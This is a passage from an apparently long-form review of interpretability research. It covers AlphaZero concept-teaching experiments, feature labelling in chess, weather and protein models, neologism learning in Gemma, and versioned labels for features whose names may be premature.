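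The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. By the third phase, the players had practised on a dozen or more unusual puzzles and knew what kind of answer AlphaZero tends to give. Just learning to distrust the obvious move and look for a quiet one would probably raise a player's score, even if the player learned no particular concept.

Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have primed players to look for non-obvious ideas. They reply that top players routinely look for such ideas, so they should be less susceptible to this priming than weaker players. That is reasonable, but these players had found only a quarter of AlphaZero's moves before the lesson, so a general hint could still have helped them considerably. The student networks also got better at random positions after training on one concept.

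The puzzles in the third phase may also have been easier. Random assignment prevents deliberate bias, but with about four puzzles per concept in each phase, one easy puzzle can change the result by 25 percentage points. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that differences in puzzle difficulty, differences in how teachable the concepts were, and players overthinking their answers may have affected the scores.

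What the players said doesn't settle the question. One grandmaster explained the queen move to d2 by saying that it prevents a knight move, protects a square and prepares a pawn advance. This is a good explanation of the position in ordinary chess terms, but it doesn't mention anything that would connect it to the bishop puzzle. A player can understand each solution separately without noticing the concept that the puzzles supposedly share. (This was harder to notice because the puzzles weren't grouped by concept.)

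A better experiment would divide players into two groups. One would study prototypes of a concept, and the other would study equally surprising AlphaZero moves that don't involve it. Both would then solve the same new puzzles, including some from untaught concepts and some in which the obvious move is best. If the first group outperformed the second only on the concept it had studied, general practice couldn't explain the difference. Schut and colleagues used a similar control for their student networks. They have also published the puzzles, so other researchers could run this test even though AlphaZero is not public.

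The results show that grandmasters can agree with AlphaZero more often after a short lesson using only examples, but are weaker evidence that the players learned the specific concepts in the vectors.

### Labelling features in Leela Chess Zero

Later work has mostly used Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design, and this time with dictionaries of features. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, adapted Schut and colleagues' comparison of better and worse lines. The autoencoder receives the activity for a starting position together with that for a later position in one of the lines. Training pushes one set of features, c, to be the same for both lines, and another set, d, to be active for only one of them:

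loss = ‖c⁺ − c⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁

The first term is zero when the c features have the same activations in both lines. The symbol ⊙ means feature-by-feature multiplication, so the second term is zero when no d feature is active in both lines. Poupart adds both terms to the usual penalties for poor reconstruction and for too many active features.

Poupart picked a few features by hand and named them from the boards that activated them most, including one for piece safety and one for rook threats. The features did not separate good lines from bad ones very well. A classifier that used only the d features reached an F1 of 0.57, compared with 0.54 for the c features, which were supposed to carry no such information. The names may still describe the boards, but there is little evidence that these features represent the reasons for Leela's plans.

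*Chessformer* (2026) trains a transcoder on the chess model Maia-3. A transcoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts a component's output instead of rebuilding its input. The paper avoids hand-picking features by showing the first 20 in each layer, with the positions that activate them most strongly. The numbering is arbitrary, so these features are close to a random sample, and readers can see how many have an obvious meaning. Maia-3 represents each square separately, so the paper can also mark the square on which a feature is active.

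*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) has the most thorough labelling so far. Lin, Jin and colleagues studied BT4, a version of Leela that plays at grandmaster level even without searching ahead. They trained transcoders and used a similar method for the model's attention, which moves information between squares. This gave them 32,768 features in each of 15 layers.

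To label a feature, they looked at the squares on which it was most active, guessed a meaning, and turned the guess into a rule that they could check against other positions. A feature counted as active on a square if it exceeded 10% of its maximum. Here are five of the 21 features they list, with F1 calculated from their figures:

| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
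| Opponent's piece that a pawn can capture | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Square to which the model's preferred move goes | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Square where the opponent's queen threatens mate in one | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Square from which the model's preferred move starts | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The last two features would fail the F1 cut-off of 0.5 that Simon and Zou used for proteins. Lin and colleagues think low recall usually means the feature responds to a narrower version of the concept in the rule. The last feature would then respond to some particular kind of starting square, which its name leaves out.

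Three players, rated from about 1000 to over 2100 Elo, found the features fairly consistent. They scored how well each feature's examples fitted together on a scale from 1 to 5. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 and attention features 3.73, compared with 2.05 for single neurons.

Lin and colleagues also tested some names by changing feature activations. In one position, White can give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, but the model gives this move a probability of only 28.8%. One feature supposedly marks squares that an opposing rook defends, and it is inactive on h7. When they copied the feature's activation from another square to h7, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%, as if a rook now defended the pawn.

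In a second, more direct test, removing White's own pawn from g2 raises the probability of the mating move to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn on the board but switching off the "own pawn" feature on g2 raises it to 90.6%. Switching off the feature therefore has almost the same effect as removing the pawn, which is very strong evidence for the feature's name, though only in this one position.

Most of BT4's roughly 490,000 features have no such label. Language models struggled to describe them even when given the board and the active squares, and Lin and colleagues could not interpret some of them. They suggest that these features may reveal reasoning unlike human intuition, but neither they nor Poupart tested whether players could learn a feature from examples. Leela suits that test better than AlphaZero because anyone can download it, find new positions that activate a feature, and check whether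 a player has learned to recognise them.

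## Recording a feature that has no human name

A feature can have no word that fits it, even when people can predict from its exemplars what will activate it and it has passed every control. The researcher who found it then has to write down enough for other people to find the same feature, recognise what it responds to, and notice if the record is wrong.

Feature 1710 in Liu and colleagues' main GraphCast dictionary is a good practice case. It is the dictionary's second-best match for the position of tropical cyclones, but its median F1 of 0.203 is too low to name it after them. Around a storm, it is also more active where the pressure has dropped less, which readers wouldn't expect of a feature named "cyclone". Most of the tests still need doing, so any label has to be provisional.

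### Five ways to record it

| Option | Feature 1710 | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier and exemplars | "Layer 8, seed 50108, feature 1710", with maps | The exact feature and the raw evidence | Searching by topic |
| Long description in known terms | "Active near tropical cyclones, more strongly where pressure has dropped less" | A claim that anyone can check | Whatever those terms leave out |
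| Name for a group of features | "Layer 8 cyclone features" | A pattern that survives retraining | Differences within the group |
| Provisional name with its evidence | "Cyclone surroundings (unconfirmed)", with scores | Convenience and the reasons for doubt | The doubt, once people copy only the name |
| New word | "Florn" | Brevity, without an old word's associations | Any meaning for people who haven't seen the exemplars |

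Every record needs the full identifier, not just the number, because MacMillan and Ouellette's feature 1710, which tracks Arctic sea ice, also comes from layer 8 of GraphCast.

A group name is the best choice when individual features don't reappear after retraining. The name "layer 8 cyclone features" applies to all five of Liu and colleagues' layer 8 dictionaries, but "feature 1710" exists in only one. The boundary of the group is somewhat arbitrary because Liu and colleagues settled on four features only after looking at the first dictionary.

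*Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) gives provisional names to features of a language model. A search by label finds candidate features. A language model then reads the labels that led to each feature and texts that activate it, and proposes a more exact name. The record keeps the original label to show how the search reached the feature, and keeps the new name only while activations and later checks support it.

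The record should also include who or what wrote the name. *A Variability-Based Framework for Interpretable Naming in Formal and Relational Concept Analysis* (2026) had ChatGPT and Claude name groups of pizzerias with shared properties. For one group, both preferred "Vegan Pesto Pizzeria", but only some of their alternatives added "summer". Someone choosing from another run's list could easily have picked a narrower name.

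For most features, the safest record combines the identifier, the exemplars and a provisional long description. All three take little effort to produce, and each compensates for a weakness in the others.

### A sample record

| Field | Entry for feature 1710 |
|---|---|
| Model | GraphCast, 0.25-degree version, code commit a64f793 |
| Layer | 8 of 16, activity at the mesh points |
| Dictionary | TopK, 4,096 features, 32 active per point, seed 50108, archive version 1.0.0 |
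| Label | Version 1, provisional: "Active near tropical cyclones, more strongly where pressure has dropped less" |
| Exemplars | 1 September 2019, 18:00 UTC, with cyclones Dorian and Juliette; add one map per storm, including moderate activations |
| Counterexamples | Still to collect: cyclones without activation, activation without a cyclone, strong winter storms |
| Closest known concept | Gale-force area of a tropical cyclone, median F1 0.203 |
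| Tests passed | Overlap with cyclones far above chance over 2,115 time steps in 2018–2019 |
| Tests still to run | Prediction on other years, random-weight control, matching to features from other seeds, intervention |
| What would change the label | Equal activity around winter storms; a better fit to the storm's past or future position; an intervention that changes something other than cyclones |

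The F1 of 0.203 is consistent with two very different cases. The feature could cover the whole storm and have an active area about nine times as large, or it could lie entirely inside the storm and cover about a ninth of it. "Wide surroundings of a cyclone" would suit the first case and "one part of a cyclone" the second. Precision and recall would show which case is closer, and anyone can calculate them from the archived dictionary.

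The pressure result is ambiguous too, because a ring around the eye and a patch to one side of it would both be more active where the pressure has dropped less. If the patch is usually on the side the storm is moving towards, the feature may fit the storm's position six hours later better than its current one, so the record lists past and future positions among the things that could change the label.

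### The argument for new words

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that models and people divide up the world differently, and they expect even a model's version of a familiar concept to differ from the human one. Using the existing word for both hides the difference. In 2017, for example, researchers found a neuron that roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would rather call its concept "sentiment_M", with M for machine, to remind people that they don't yet know how it differs from sentiment.

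They think a new word is useful if it has the right level of detail. A word for the exact positions of the chairs around one table would have little use, while "thing" applies to everything and conveys almost nothing. "Doomscroll" falls in between. People also have to be able to learn the concept with some help, even if they couldn't have found it alone, as in the study of grandmasters and AlphaZero. And the word should combine with others, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

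*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review published in November 2026, accepts that a concept can be a coherent, reusable unit inside a model without having a natural human description. It adds that researchers have done little to characterise such concepts, so the case for new words still depends more on argument than on worked examples.

### Teaching a language model a new word

The worked examples so far come from language models. In an early experiment, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim had Gemma score its own answers, then trained a new word on the answers it scored highest and lowest. Gemma refused when they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" this word. The refusal was informative because the answers Gemma had scored lowest were often refusals.

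Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, developed this into a general method, which they tested on a newer Gemma model:

1. Add a word to the model's vocabulary, and start its vector (its embedding) at that of an unrelated word.
2. Add "Give me a … answer", with the new word in the gap, to 700 questions, and pair each with three answers that show the concept.
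3. Adjust only the new word's vector until the model favours these answers over its usual ones. The rest of the model stays fixed.
4. Ask the model what the word means.
5. Replace the word with the model's description, and check whether the answers still show the concept.

They measure success by how much of the gap between the model's normal answers and the training answers each wording closes:

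gap closed = (score with the wording − normal score) / (training score − normal score)

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Short text | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Long text | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 24% |
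| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

For the long descriptions, Gemma answered 12 questions about the word and a second model condensed its replies into an instruction. These descriptions work surprisingly well on average, but a good score doesn't make a description right. The training answers for "wrong answer" were factually wrong or otherwise flawed, while the description included instructions to reply with a random word or a string of characters. It still scored 127%, because nonsense also counts as a wrong answer. A model can also use a word correctly without being able to explain it. With "like", the new word worked perfectly but the description mostly failed, although a person could explain the concept in one short sentence.

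### Machine-only synonyms

When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word for single-sentence answers, its suggestions included "lack". They assumed this was a mistake until they asked for "a lack answer" and the average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, 65% of the way to a single sentence. The same request cut the median answer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because to people they seem unrelated to the new word, but they affect the model in much the same way.

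*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about this work, argues that "lack" describes the new word better than "single-sentence" does, because asking for one sentence doesn't produce the same terse tone. But Gemma's reason for suggesting "lack" was nonsense. It wrote that the new word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and listed synonyms for that.

Other words on Gemma's lists seem to have a more ordinary source: they reflect the word training started from, rather than what training added. The vector for short answers started at "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". The vector for frequent use of "like" started at "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". A simple check would be to repeat the training from several starting words and keep only the synonyms that recur.

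If only models test a feature's name, a machine-only synonym can pass. A person trying to predict short answers would find the label "lack" useless, however well it works on Gemma.

### What would have to change for weather and proteins

GraphCast has no vocabulary and can't answer questions. A researcher could train a new vector and add it to the model's activity at chosen mesh points, but a feature's direction is already a vector of that kind. To get a description, the researcher would need a second model that reads GraphCast's activity and writes English. That model would have to learn from maps that people had already described, so it might struggle with the patterns that have no name.

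Protein models at least have a vocabulary of amino acids. A researcher could put a new symbol at the start of each sequence and train that symbol to make the model favour proteins that activate the feature. But if asked for synonyms of the symbol, the model could still only produce amino acids. RumiFold, which began as a general-purpose language model, might be able to answer in words, but researchers would first have to check that it describes known features correctly.

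The training examples are also harder to choose. A program can check whether an answer is short by counting words, but for an unnamed feature, researchers would have to pick examples by the feature's own activations, so any mistakes in the dictionary would carry over to the new word. Finally, the check in step 5 would have to test whether people can use the description to predict where the feature will be active in new maps or proteins.

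### The case for existing words

People rarely need a single word for a concept, because they can combine the ones they have. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), people named a language model's concepts after seeing only the words that were unusually common for each one. The names averaged 4.1 words. Peng and colleagues go further and define a concept by its description in ordinary language. This definition is practical, but it excludes concepts that have no such description, so it isn't evidence that none exist.

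Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede that a description may exist for any concept, but they object that it could be long and awkward to use, like having to describe a house every time instead of saying "house". One of their examples of a word that English lacks is the Dutch "gezelligheid", yet they explain it in about a dozen words. The two sides therefore disagree more about when a concept should have its own word than about what language can express.

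A new word adds little when a concept already has a good description. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, compared new words with plain instructions on another small model, Mistral 7B. For short answers, the word closed 95.5% of the gap and the instruction 94.8%. For answers suited to children, the word closed 69.2% and the instruction 85.7%. Using both new words together cut the child-friendly score to 23.4%, so words trained separately may not combine well.

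New words look better for concepts that are hard to describe. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained a new word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to Gemma's usual ones. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the word and 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt. They didn't compare the word with a written description, so a description might also work.

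Feature 1710 is a fair test of both views. Suppose researchers call whatever it responds to "florn". The word doesn't help forecasters recognise the pattern, because those who have seen the maps already can and those who haven't learn nothing from it. Two researchers could also talk for some time before noticing that one uses "florn" for a ring around the storm and the other for the air ahead of it. With the long description, they would discover the disagreement as soon as they checked it against a map.

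The word also fails Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim's test of reuse. Nobody has shown that feature 1710 has a counterpart in the other four dictionaries, so "florn" might be no more reusable than the word for the chairs. They are right that "cyclone surroundings" could make people assume too much, but the identifier avoids that just as well. Existing words are the better choice here. A new word would start to be justified if the same pattern turned up in several dictionaries, forecasters could tell it from near misses, and every description they tried failed.

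### How a premature name spreads

A feature's name in a public atlas can end up attached to millions of proteins. Biohub's *ESMC SAE Overview* describes the ESM Atlas, a map of 6.8 billion proteins that uses about 16,000 ESMC features with descriptions written by agents. In Biohub's webinar *ESMC Interpretability and the ESM Atlas*, researchers teach users to find proteins with related functions through shared features, even when no database has annotated the proteins. This method is useful if the descriptions are right, but the description of feature 14 would fit almost any protein. Feature 14 is active in 3.7% of the proteins Biohub counted. At the same rate, it would be active in about 250 million proteins in the atlas.

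A wrong name can also generate false evidence for itself. Simon and Zou suggest using features from ESM-2 to fill in missing database annotations. If someone annotates a protein from a feature's mistaken name and the annotation enters a database, later studies that match features against that database will count the protein as evidence for the name. Annotations that come from features should therefore be marked so that later studies can exclude them.

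A published name can lead people to use a feature in new ways. For example, someone might trust the name of Evo 2's "prophage" feature and use it as a detector. Without a test like the one in *LAMBDA*, they would not have known that it is unreliable in some genomes.

Versioned labels limit the damage by keeping the feature's identifier fixed while its name changes. A history for the Evo 2 feature might look like this:

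| Version | Label | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prophage | Active on annotated prophages |
| 2 | Prophages and CRISPR arrays | Also active on CRISPR arrays, even with scrambled spacers |
| 3 | Prophages and CRISPR arrays; unreliable as a detector in some genomes | Results from *LAMBDA* |

Each version should also give its date, its author and the data behind it. Old versions should stay visible so that a reader of an earlier paper can see what the name meant in that paper. A retrained dictionary should get new identifiers, because its features may differ from the old ones even if they have the same numbers. Liu and colleagues have archived their dictionaries and code under a version number, so the labels refer to a fixed version.

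None of this helps once someone copies the word "prophage" into a spreadsheet without the feature's number. An atlas can make that less likely by including the identifier, label version and test status in every download.
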